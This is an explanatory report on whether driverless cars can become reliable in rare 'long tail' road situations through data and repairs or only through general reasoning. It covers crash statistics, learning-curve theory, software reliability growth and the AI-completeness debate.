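# Heavy-tailed failures and AI-complete problems: can machines become reliable in rare situations without general intelligence?

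## The question and the terms it depends on

Machine-learning systems learn tasks from examples, and they tend to fail in situations that the examples covered thinly or left out. Driverless cars are the best-known case, because drivers meet an enormous variety of rare situations and one bad mistake can kill. Engineers and AI researchers disagree about what it takes to handle such situations. Some expect more data, targeted repairs and careful engineering to lower the failure rate as far as anyone needs. Others think the remaining cases require general reasoning, the ability to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation from broad knowledge of the world, without examples of that situation. They expect reliability to stall until machines can do this.

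Forecasters care about the answer because it affects when machines can take over certain jobs. If rare cases need general reasoning, then cars that drive themselves everywhere, and machines for other jobs where a rare mistake has serious consequences, will have to wait for something close to general AI. If engineering is enough, each job could be automated on its own schedule, perhaps long before then.

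### A stop sign on a pole

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman shows how a small difference in a scene can change what a car should do. A car approaches a stop sign on a pole, and a person has a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is a pedestrian leaning on it. The car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is holding the pole up, they are a construction worker directing traffic, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to the side that reads "slow".

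Any good training set contains many pedestrians, poles and stop signs. The difficulty is recognizing how they relate to each other when a pedestrian is carrying a stop sign on a pole. Clues include a high-visibility jacket, a gap between the pole and the ground, and a construction zone, though the zone may be out of sight around the corner. A detailed map of fixed signs would also help, if an accurate one exists.

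Someone who trusts in data would expect to fix this quickly by collecting a few thousand pictures of held signs, labelling them and retraining. A sceptic would point to further cases, such as Koopman's examples of a stop sign folded flat against the side of a school bus, a crossing guard's paddle hanging upside down, and a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Each of these can be fixed too, but a human driver needs none of the fixes because she understands what a stop sign is for. The two sides disagree about whether new cases become rare fast enough for fixing them one by one to work.

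### Tail cases and heavy tails

The held sign is a tail case: a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary things, that a system has seldom or never encountered. Engineers more often say "edge case", a looser term that can mean an extreme situation or just an unusual one. The rarity that matters is rarity in the system's training, which can differ a good deal from rarity on the road. Yellow raincoats are ordinary, but Koopman's team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman's more exotic example is a stop sign he has seen at naval air stations, where drivers yield to crossing jet fighters.

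A heavy tail is a distribution in which many kinds of event are each rare but are together too common to ignore. Ordinary sampling misses most of them. Koopman compares this to trying to learn the payouts of the Powerball lottery by buying a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample will almost certainly lack the outcome people care about most. Unlike a lottery with its single grand prize, streets have many kinds of rare event that matter, partly because ordinary things combine. A hundred common features of a street scene, taken three at a time, give 161,700 combinations, and a thousand give about 166 million. Most of those combinations are harmless, but nobody can say in advance which ones are.

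The shape of the tail affects how quickly a car can be made reliable by fixing one kind of failure at a time. Two imaginary cars both fail once every 10,000 miles. Car A fails in ten kinds of situation, each of which occurs once in 100,000 miles, so ten repairs make it perfect. Car B fails in 100,000 kinds of situation, each of which occurs once in a billion miles, so ten repairs cut its failure rate by only a hundredth of one percent. Its failures would also take a long time to find. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that shares a parent with Google, reported in June 2026 that its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. At about that mileage, a fleet would meet any particular one of Car B's situations about once every five years.

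Car B may still be fixable, because many of its 100,000 situations may share a cause. A failure class is a set of situations, such as flooded roads, in which a system fails for the same reason. A repair that addresses that reason fixes the whole class. Engineers could manage fifty such classes, but if nearly every situation is its own class, repairs will never catch up, and only a general ability to handle unfamiliar situations would help.

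### Nines and their units

Engineers count reliability in nines. Each added nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The rate is meaningless without a unit, such as per mile, per trip or per task, but people often leave the unit out. Russell Ong, who leads product management at the data-labelling firm iMerit, told Tech Brew that executives would be comfortable if the requirement were 99.9 percent, but that traditional carmakers have learned "it's closer to 99.997%". That figure has no unit. It would mean a failure about every 33,000 miles if measured per mile, about every 33,000 trips if measured per trip, and about every hour if measured per camera image at ten images a second.

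A car that is 99.99 percent reliable per mile fails once every 10,000 miles, so a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week fails 400 times a week. Oh (2026) reported for Sherwood News that Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week earlier in 2026. At 99.99 percent reliability per trip, 50 of those rides would fail each week. The per-mile figure allows eight times as many failures because the fleet drives eight miles per ride, including miles without passengers. A car that is 99.99 percent reliable per mile is therefore only about 99.92 percent reliable per trip, and a company could truthfully advertise either number.

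Human drivers are much more reliable than the car in the example, at least at avoiding fatal crashes. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes the official count. Its *Quick Facts 2024* reports 36,297 fatal crashes over 3.294 trillion miles, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. That is one fatal crash every 91 million miles, a success rate of about 99.999999 percent per mile, or eight nines, four more than the car's. The human success rate is much lower when milder crashes are counted too, and it depends on the source. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit, includes crashes that nobody reported to the police and puts the 2024 total at 13.1 million, about twice NHTSA's 6.18 million.

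| What counts as a failure | Miles per failure | Success per mile | At 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure, imaginary car with four nines per mile | 10,000 | 99.99% | 400 a week |
| Any crash, human drivers, 2024 (NSC) | about 251,000 | 99.9996% | 16 a week |
| Police-reported crash, human drivers, 2024 (NHTSA) | about 533,000 | 99.9998% | 7 or 8 a week |
| Fatal crash, human drivers, 2024 (NHTSA) | about 91 million | 99.999999% | one every 23 weeks |

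Newer figures exist, but they count deaths, and one crash can kill several people, so they aren't directly comparable with the fatal crashes in the last row. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The 2025 death rate matches the 2024 rate of fatal crashes only by coincidence. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02. As the death rate for human drivers falls, the standard that machines have to meet is slowly rising.

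A fleet's fatal crash rate is not directly comparable with the national one, because an operator counts every fatal crash that involves one of its cars, whereas the national figure counts a collision between two cars once. The comparable figure for human drivers is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes, which NSC lists as 55,620 for 2024, or one for every 59 million miles. Risk also varies widely by place and driver. In 2025 the estimated rate ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, and alcohol-impaired driving accounted for about 30 percent of deaths in 2024. A robotaxi that matched the national average would therefore still be a worse driver than a careful, sober person on the same streets.

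### Three meanings of "reliable"

A unit is useful only if people agree on what counts as a failure. In arguments about driverless cars, "reliable" can mean that the car avoids crashes, obeys the rules of the road, or finishes the trip without human help. A car can easily meet one of these standards and fail another, as the example of the worker with the sign shows.

Suppose the car treats the held sign as a fixed one. It stops, then drives into the work zone while the sign still reads "stop". It has broken a rule, but on most days it hits nothing, so its crash record stays clean. If the car instead stays put after the worker has turned the sign to "slow", it has hit nothing and may have broken no rule, but it has not finished its trip and is holding up the traffic behind it. The car could also send its camera view to a person in an office, who gives it the right answer. This is remote assistance,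 in which people at a distance answer a driverless car's questions or guide it when it is unsure. The car then delivers its passenger without crashing or breaking a rule, but it has needed a person's help.

A good score on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the others. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's figures to June 2026, which cover 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle). They show 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have in the same areas. The figures don't measure how often the cars ran a stop sign held by a person or had to call for help. Koopman would also count a dangerous error against safety even if it hurt no one, because such errors will eventually hurt someone as a fleet grows.

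### "AI-complete"

The idea that rare cases need general reasoning has an older name in computer science, AI-completeness. A problem is AI-complete if solving it fully would require solving general artificial intelligence. According to the online forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete". It was in use by 1987, when Erik Mueller wrote in his doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, that daydreaming was another AI-complete problem, and that whoever solved one such problem could solve them all. In 1991 Eric Raymond added a definition to the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang.

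"AI-complete" is modelled on "NP-complete" but is much less precise. NP-complete problems are problems whose answers are quick to check, and mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all the rest. No one has proved anything similar about driving or translation. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy proposed a formal definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if a human can solve it and every other AI problem can be efficiently converted into it. But most AI problems have no exact statement, so there is nothing definite to convert. In practice, calling a problem AI-complete expresses a judgement that it is very hard because solving it requires general intelligence.

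Researchers used to list machine translation and computer vision as AI-complete, and large language models now translate. Either translation never needed general intelligence, or machines became more general in learning to do it. Much the same ambiguity will apply to driving. Researchers also listed dealing with unexpected circumstances in any real-world task, which is closer to the subject of this report. The expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from hand-written rules, worked on restricted problems but broke down in circumstances outside their original context.

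### Three answers

On the engineering view, engineers only have to catch enough tail cases that people will accept the risk from the rest. A fleet helps because it gains driving experience much faster than any human driver can. Waymo equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes behind the wheel, so a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers between four and five driving lifetimes every week. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles, which most people will never see, comes up about twenty times a year, and one repair then goes to every car. Engineers operate the system, wait for failures and repair each one, a cycle they call drive/fail/fix. Simulation can supply situations that the fleet has not met. The company also chooses its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its cars may work, and can leave out the parts of the tail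 it is not ready for.

Raw mileage is less useful than it sounds, though. Tech Brew reports that Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, has said less than 1 percent of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, and that Motional built a separate machine-learning system to find the helpful data.

Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless-technology company May Mobility, holds the general-reasoning view. He compares the engineers' programme to a game of Pokémon, where the aim is to collect every case so that no surprise can hurt you. He thinks this works badly because the tail is so long that cars meet new situations all the time. A sixteen-year-old with six hours of driver's education, he argues, can still reason her way through a scene she has never met. He says memorising cases takes hundreds of millions of miles of data, far more than reasoning about how people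 and the world behave. Koopman's examples also support this view, because they involve local behaviour that a driver can anticipate by knowing the reasons for it: residents leave out chairs to hold a parking space, families walk to worship on a Friday evening, and students dash across a busy road because class is about to start.

The sixteen-year-old is also a reminder that someone can reason well about strange situations and still drive badly in ordinary ones. NHTSA notes that motor vehicle crashes were the leading cause of death at her age in 2022, though this is partly because so little else kills people that young. General reasoning might be necessary for the last few nines of reliability but far from sufficient.

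Koopman takes a third position, the stop-or-ask view. He doubts that anyone will solve the heavy tail by training in the foreseeable future, and notes that people haven't mastered it either. A human driver who meets something new often senses only that something is wrong, and slows down to have time to improvise. A car could be safe in the same way if it detected that a situation was unfamiliar and then called for remote assistance or made a safe stop, which means halting where the risk is low when it cannot continue. The machine would need much less than general reasoning, since people would supply the common sense.

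It does require a reliable alarm, which Koopman regards as a large unsolved problem because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in cases they were never trained on. A frozen road or a flood may at least look unlike anything in the training data, but the worker's sign looks like a familiar stop sign, pole and pedestrian. A car that mistakes it for a fixed sign may do so with high confidence.

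## Theory: how fast failures fall when rare cases are heavy-tailed

Fixing rare cases one at a time works only if new ones become scarce quickly enough, which depends on the shape of the tail. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) presents about the simplest model of this relationship. Hutter built it to explain why the errors of large neural networks fall as a power of the amount of training data, but the same math applies to rare situations on a road.

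### A learner that only remembers

Suppose every situation belongs to one of an infinite list of types, and each type has one right response. A learner stores every type it meets, together with the right response. It never fails on a type it has stored, but it always fails on a new one because it cannot apply what it learned from one type to another.

After n examples, this learner fails on the next one only if none of the n was of the same type. For a type with frequency f, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − f)^n, and the chance that it then turns up is f. Multiplying the two and adding over all types gives the expected error:

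error after n examples = the sum, over all types, of f(1 − f)^n

A type that makes up one example in a thousand has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the first 100 examples, a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the first 1,000, and less than a 0.01 percent chance of not appearing in the first 10,000. As a rule of thumb, after n examples the learner has stored the types that are more common than 1/n and is missing the rarer ones.

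If the frequencies follow a power law, the k-th most common type has a frequency proportional to k^(−b), with b greater than 1. Roughly the first n^(1/b) types then have frequencies above 1/n. The types beyond position K have a combined frequency that shrinks as K^(−(b−1)). Substituting n^(1/b) for K gives an error that falls as n^(−(b−1)/b). Hutter reaches the same exponent with a more careful integral, and his simulations match it closely.

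A smaller b means a heavier tail. The types beyond the thousand most common together make up 0.06 percent of what happens if b is 2, but about 15 percent if b is 1.25. The scaling exponent, (b−1)/b, is one half when b is 2, so each additional nine of reliability takes 100 times as much data. When b is 1.25, the exponent is one fifth, and each nine takes 100,000 times as much.

If there are only m types, all equally common, the error falls as e^(−n/m), and each nine takes the same additional amount of data, about 2.3 × m examples. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's claim that each nine takes equal work would then hold for data. If the list of types is endless but their frequencies fall off exponentially, each nine takes ten times as much data as the one before. If the frequencies follow a power law, each nine takes more than ten times as much.

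Even with a moderately heavy tail, adding a nine of reliability takes a great many miles. Waymo's fleet had driven 271 million rider-only miles by June 2026. If it learned as in Hutter's model, from road miles alone, and b were 2, it would reach its next nine at 27 billion miles, after about 130 more years of driving at 4 million miles a week. If b were 1.5, it would take about 1,300 years. A fleet a hundred times larger would cut these times to about 16 months and 13 years.

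Hutter also tested the model on text, where the types are words. In the opening of a book from a standard collection of test files, the word frequencies were very close to a power law, and more than half of the words occurred only once. The error followed a power law for a while and then fell faster, because the file contained a limited number of different words. The number of different kinds of events on roads may be limited too, but a fleet would benefit only if it had encountered nearly all of them.

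*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same exponent from a more general model and shows that it still holds under the more realistic assumption that the learner has to see each type several times, not just once. A learner that needs 50 examples of each type needs about 50 times as much data to reach any given error, but each additional nine of reliability still multiplies the data it needs by the same factor.

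Generalization is the more serious gap. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, and he doesn't know whether the link between the two exponents holds outside the model. His analysis nearly carries over to a learner that sorts situations into fixed groups and treats each group alike, with "type" in the analysis read as "failure class". But he thinks it more plausible that the groups change as the learner sees more data. A system that learns to treat all flooded roads alike, and then all impassable roads alike, has a shorter list of classes to learn, perhaps with a different b.

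### Noise from ordinary driving

Common examples don't harm Hutter's learner, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that they do harm a neural network that learns by imitating drivers, because examples of ordinary traffic drown out most of what it could learn from rare events. Both work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

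Situations with more than one right answer cause the trouble. Behind a parked van, one driver pulls out and another waits, and each recording shows only what that driver did. Even after the network has learned that both are fine, recordings of the two choices keep pushing it in opposite directions.

The analysis of this effect uses an invented data set in which 90 percent of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct labels. The other 10 percent are rare types, each with a single correct label, and their frequencies follow a power law. A small network trains on this data by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the network's weights a little after each example or small batch.

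A rare type with frequency p appears about pT times in T training steps. Each appearance moves the relevant weight in the correct direction, so the signal grows as pT. The common examples move that weight at random and partly cancel, so the noise grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The network learns the type once the signal-to-noise ratio, p√(Td), passes some constant, which takes about 1/(dp²) steps.

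Hutter's learner needs about 1/p examples to learn a case of probability p. The Mobileye requirement grows with the square of 1/p, so the exponent that sets how fast failures fall with more data halves to (b−1)/(2b). Each added nine of reliability therefore multiplies the required data by the square of the factor in Hutter's model.

| Tail (b) | Exponent, Hutter | Data for one nine, Hutter | Exponent, Mobileye | Data for one nine, Mobileye |
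|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 100 times | 1/4 | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1,000 times | 1/6 | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 1/5 | 100,000 times | 1/10 | 10 billion times |

There are several reasons to doubt that the last column is right for real systems. If it were, a system that learned to drive by imitation alone could not realistically become highly reliable.

The derivation estimates how signal and noise grow, and it has a gap. In the authors' ideal solution, the units that handle rare types are switched off whenever a common example appears. A unit is not adjusted while it is off, so common examples would stop adding noise to it once the network came close to that solution. The authors do not show that training keeps the network away from it. The size of d also matters. If d is 50,000, about the number of pixels in a small image, the noise is no obstacle for types more common than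 about one in 50,000, because encountering an example of the type takes longer than overcoming the noise.

Ambiguous labels alone do not halve the exponent either. Hutter extended his model to noisy labels and found the same power law for the tail, plus a separate term for estimating the right answer from noisy labels. His learner keeps a separate tally for each type, so noise in one type doesn't affect what it learns about another. In Mobileye's network, by contrast, common and rare types share weights. The halving therefore results from one way of training, which engineers can change.

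The evidence from language models is weaker than it looks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for exponents below 0.1, and their formula gives 0.1 when b is 1.25. But they chose that value of b to get this exponent and did not measure it in driving data. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the language model Chinchilla at DeepMind in 2022, fitted larger exponents, about 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size. Exponents below 0.1 come from the earlier scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. At 0.28, each extra nine of reliability takes about 3,700 times as much data, which is still a huge increase but far less than the 10 billion times needed at 0.1.

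These exponents also describe loss, which for a language model measures how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Loss is not a failure rate. When a driving network behind a parked van gives equal odds to pulling out and waiting, its loss is high, but it has made no error. A network could also have a low average loss and still fail every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist, to use the authors' own example. The companion article *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) takes an exponent of 0.1 and calculates that cutting loss from one in a hundred to one in a million would take 10^40 times as much data. Because that figure is about loss, we can learn little from it about how many miles a car needs.

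The companion article appeared on the same day and promotes Meteor, Mobileye's in-house tool for finding and naming failure classes. The authors therefore have a commercial reason to present plain scaling as hopeless, though they say that learned driving can work with better-chosen data.

Liu and Feng (2022) described a similar problem in an earlier academic paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Most driving data contain little information about dangerous events, so training on all the data gives a very noisy estimate of how to change the network. If dangerous events make up a share ρ of the data, this estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that ignores the ordinary examples. When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. The result assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that the size of an adjustment does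 not depend on whether the example was dangerous. Liu and Feng think the second assumption fits best early in training.

Their proof suggests training on the dangerous events alone. This is hard to do, because the network has to learn from near misses that the car handled well as well as from crashes, and someone has to decide which seconds of a recording count as dangerous. Even a perfect filter only removes the noise. The fleet must still drive until it meets each rare event, so at best filtering reduces the driving needed for each extra nine of reliability to Hutter's figure. Getting below that takes examples that did not come from the road, or a learner that can apply what it knows about one situation to another.

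### Learning the parts of a scene

The held stop sign in Koopman's example is made of familiar parts. A learner that knew the parts might handle many combinations it had never seen, and the enormous number of combinations would then matter much less.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) tested this idea on artificial data in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. They wrote a grammar that expands a label into a short string of symbols, then expands each symbol into further symbols, and so on for a few levels. Each symbol can expand in several ways, under rules shared across the whole data set. The network receives the final string and has to work back to the label.

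When all the rules are equally common, reuse greatly reduces the number of examples the network needs. A formula from the group's earlier work puts that number at about v·m^L, where v is the number of symbols at each level, m the number of rules for each symbol and L the number of levels. With 25 symbols, 25 rules, three levels and symbols that expand in pairs, this is about 390,000 examples. The grammar can produce about 153 billion different inputs, so the network can learn to classify them after seeing roughly one in 390,000. Its error drops steeply once it has enough examples.

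The steep drop disappears when some rules are much rarer than others. Cagnetta and colleagues gave the rules at one level power-law frequencies and trained deep networks on the resulting data. After a long early phase, the error fell as a power law with exponent (b−1)/b, exactly as in Hutter's model. The networks could not deduce the rare rules from the common ones, so they learned each rare rule only after it appeared in training. They were not simply memorizing whole inputs, since any particular input is far too rare for that.

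A network that has learned the parts can therefore handle a new combination if its training data included every part, and every rule that gives the parts their meaning, often enough. It can probably handle a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat beside a school bus in fog. The held sign is harder because, although workers, poles and signs may be common, the rule that a sign in a worker's hand applies until the worker turns it is rare. Still, there are far fewer rules to learn than scenes.

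The researchers drew their rules at random, so no human or machine could have worked out a rare rule without seeing it. Traffic is less arbitrary, so a driver who has never seen a worker hold a sign can guess what the sign means from knowing why the worker is there. The two camps disagree about how much of the tail a machine could handle without such guesses.

The same study weakens Mobileye's appeal to language models a little further. When the networks learned to predict the next symbol, as language models do, the exponent depended on the layers of the grammar and not on how rare the rare rules were. A small exponent in a language model is therefore poor evidence that a heavy tail is slowing its improvement.

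### Finding and fixing faults

Besides adding data, engineers look for the cause of each failure and repair it. Software engineers worked out how far this drive/fail/fix method can go long before robotaxis existed. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) found an upper limit on the failure rate that holds however rare the individual faults are.

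The derivation assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each fault causes failures at its own steady rate, and that engineers remove a fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure. A fault with rate r remains after T miles with probability e^(−rT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is then r·e^(−rT). This is small if r is tiny, because the fault seldom causes a failure, and small if r is large, because engineers have almost certainly removed the fault. The contribution is largest where its derivative with respect to r, (1 − rT)·e^(−rT), is zero, which happens at r = 1/T. The maximum is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, so N faults together contribute at most N/(eT).

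A car that starts with fifty faults would, after 100 million miles of driving and repairing, fail on average at most once every 5.4 million miles. Ten times the mileage lowers this maximum average failure rate tenfold. To calculate it, engineers need to know how many faults the car started with, but not how rare each one is.

The limit N/(eT) becomes useless as the number of faults N grows. If a car starts with an overall failure rate R, shared equally among N faults, its failure rate after T miles is R·e^(−RT/N). As N grows with R and T fixed, the exponent approaches zero and the failure rate approaches R, while the limit grows without bound. Bishop and Bloomfield themselves note that with infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and repair leave the failure rate unchanged.

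Car B, the imaginary car with 100,000 kinds of failure that each occur once in a billion miles, illustrates a large but finite N. At first it fails once every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles of perfect repairs it fails once every 11,000 miles, and after a billion, once every 27,000. After 10 billion miles it fails only once every 220 million, because it has already encountered nearly every kind of failure. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need 48 years to get there, and its engineers would see little improvement in the first few years.

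*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman 2018), presented at a NASA workshop, makes a similar point with two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each occurs about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals 1 percent of them, and fixing those improves the car from 1 million miles per surprise to 1.01 million. Before the repairs both cars have the same failure rate, so distinguishing them would require a record of which surprises occurred and how often.

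Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warns that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by "a simplistic drive/fail/fix development process". The ceiling applies to a fixed number of test miles. A drive/fail/fix programme with perfect repairs behaves almost like Hutter's learner, since r·e^(−rT) and f(1 − f)^n are almost equal for rare events. Under a power law, its failure rate therefore keeps falling as miles accumulate, and each extra nine of reliability requires about the same proportional increase in experience as it does for Hutter's learner.

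Real repairs are imperfect. If a fault has to cause several failures before engineers can diagnose it, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit rises in proportion to that number. A repair that creates a new fault does less lasting damage, because continued driving will expose the new fault too. Changes in use are harder to handle for driverless cars. When a program enters a new mode of use, exposure starts from zero for the faults that only that mode can trigger, so the failure rate can jump before it declines again. A robotaxi company faces much the same problem when it opens in a snowy city.

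The limit did reasonably well on real software. In one experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. Telephone exchanges sometimes did more than ten times better than the limit, and seem to have done worst when new exchanges came into service. But Bishop and Bloomfield could count the faults in the experiment, and for the exchanges they estimated N, the total number of faults, by multiplying the number already found by 1.5. That method is risky for a car that is still encountering new situations, because people disagree about how many faults remain undiscovered.

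### Whether real tails are this heavy

The best-known evidence on rare failures in real systems comes from IBM, where Edward Adams reported in 1984 on the faults in nine large software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use, and about 2 percent would each cause one more often than once in 50 years. Repairing the few common faults therefore brought most of the benefit but left a great many very rare ones.

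Adams's faults differ enormously in rarity, but this doesn't prove a power law. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite earlier research suggesting that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. Such rates can also differ by many factors of ten, but faults far rarer than the typical one eventually become scarce, whereas under a power law they become more and more numerous. They show that a tail close to log-normal allows a less pessimistic limit than N/(eT).

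Roads may be worse than software in this respect, because new vehicles, signs and habits keep appearing on them, while a program of fixed length has a finite number of faults. In 2018 Koopman was unsure whether the real world is heavy-tailed, and put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the title of his slide about it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua discuss heavy tails too, but call the tail "enumerable" with the right tools. If they are right, the power law ends somewhere, as it did in Hutter's book.

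A company could use its own failure log to estimate the chance that its next failure will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If a log holds 200 failures, and 60 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance is about 30 percent.

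The estimate works because it measures the same quantity as Hutter's formula. In n + 1 failures, the expected number of kinds that occur exactly once is the sum of (n + 1)·f(1 − f)^n. Dividing by n + 1 leaves the sum of f(1 − f)^n, which is the chance that the next failure after n failures is of a new kind. We can use the estimate without knowing the frequencies or assuming a power law.

The estimate would quickly distinguish the two imaginary cars. After 200 failures, Car A has had each of its ten kinds of failure about twenty times, so the estimate is zero. Almost all of Car B's 200 failures are unique, so the estimate is close to 100 percent. For a car in between, engineers can watch how the estimate changes as the log grows. If the estimate falls tenfold while the log grows a hundredfold, the exponent is about one half and b is about 2, at least over the range the log covers. Events too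 rare to have appeared yet could follow a different curve.

The log has to come from one version of the software, because a kind of failure that engineers repair after it first occurs cannot occur again and would always look unique. Two failures should count as the same kind if one repair fixes both. This grouping affects the result, since an analyst who treats all flooded roads as one kind will report a much lighter tail than one who separates underpasses from fords.

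## Theory: the argument that rare cases need general reasoning, and what each view predicts

Hutter's learner treats the tail as a very long list and works through it. People who hold the general-reasoning view object that no list is long enough, because some situations call for an understanding that no collection of past situations can supply. Their argument has four steps:

1. People can create almost any situation on a road, by accident or on purpose.
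2. In some of these situations, the right action depends on what words mean, what somebody intends, or what causes what.
3. No finite set of examples or rules covers all such situations.
4. A system without general reasoning will therefore keep failing at some rate, however much data it collects.

### Examples from one neighbourhood

In his 2017 essay *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks took his examples from the streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Many are narrow, one-way and lined with parked cars, so a driver cannot get past a stopped vehicle and has to work out why it has stopped. If it is a garbage truck, it will stop again every few yards, so it is best to take the first side street, whereas a parcel van probably won't stop again soon, so it is better to stay behind it. Honking may shame a plumber into moving his van, but it would only distress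 a frail person being helped out of a car.

Other examples involve written words and authority. The city issues partly handwritten no-parking signs for moving vans. A car should obey a police officer who directs it onto the sidewalk to get around an obstacle, but probably not a delivery driver who makes the same gesture. One morning Brooks came to a T-junction where roadworks had closed the only legal way out, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. Brooks suspected that people would end up wanting cars to be "as intelligent as a human" to handle such situations.

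In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that no list covers every case. However much data engineers collect, he writes, "there's always something new", and he gives the example of a driverless car that got stuck in concrete. He had argued in a 2016 interview that a person who comes upon a parade needs no data about parades, because she can see a lot of people and decide to wait. A car that has only memorized examples might not recognize the crowd as people.

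*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) explains why systems built on rules and systems trained on examples both fail in unfamiliar situations. The rules in the expert systems of the 1980s left out knowledge that human experts relied on subconsciously. Deep-learning systems often learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations that give the right answer in training for the wrong reason. For instance, a self-driving car might learn that stop signs stand at the corners of junctions, and then fail to recognize one that a worker holds up in the middle of a road.

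Mitchell thinks such systems lack common sense. By this she means broad knowledge of the world and the ability to use it to recognize a situation, predict what will happen and decide what to do. She thinks machines would need the basic grasp of space, time, causality, objects and other people that infants have. In 2021 she wrote that no one yet knew how to give machines this, but noted that researchers disagreed about whether bigger networks and more data would be enough.

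Some of this evidence is out of date. Brooks was "pretty sure" that no deep-learning network of 2017 could follow the directions of a police officer who clears a traffic jam by pointing out who goes first, second and third. Marcus conceded in 2023 that snow and rain were less of a problem than in 2016. The systems they described were trained on much narrower data than the general AI models of 2026. But the argument applies to any system without general reasoning, so progress on particular examples doesn't refute it.

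The argument has a weakness unrelated to improvements in technology. The situations are endless, but a car can do only a few things: steer, brake, accelerate, signal, sound the horn, or call for help, so it doesn't need a separate response for each situation. A car that stops for anything large in its path will stop for Marcus's parade even if it can't recognize a parade.

Stopping would not have helped Brooks at the T-junction, but few of his examples would cause a crash. Most concern finishing a trip, obeying the right person or staying on good terms with the neighbours, so they are better evidence that cars will keep needing help than that cars will keep hurting people.

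### Existence and frequency

The argument concludes that failures will continue "at some rate", which is consistent with any rate above zero. A robotaxi that failed once every thousand miles would be useless, but if cars failed once every trillion miles, the United States would see about three failures a year.

A commenter on Brooks's essay, signing as Brad, argued that companies put every strange event into a simulator, generate a thousand variants of it, and test each new version of the software on all of them. He granted that the number of troublesome situations would not fall to zero and might reach a plateau as new ones arose. He cared about when the number would be small enough to deploy the cars, since people also fail in strange situations and we let them drive. Brooks replied that he had trouble seeing where they disagreed. He expected engineers to solve all these problems in time,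 though perhaps not for thirty years in his own neighbourhood.

Calling driving AI-complete doesn't supply the missing rate either, because the label describes a problem's hardest cases, not how often they arise. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy starts from the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. To see whether another problem is AI-complete, he asks whether every question that could come up in such a conversation could be turned into a case of that problem. Chess doesn't qualify because a board can hold only a limited amount of information.

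Driving is arguably AI-complete. Somebody could stand at a junction with a sign that reads "Drive on only if the answer is yes" above any question, and a car would have to answer the question to know what to do. Nobody does this, so driving could be AI-complete because of cases that never happen. Similarly, computers solve large instances of many NP-complete problems every day, because the cases that arise in practice are much easier than the worst ones.

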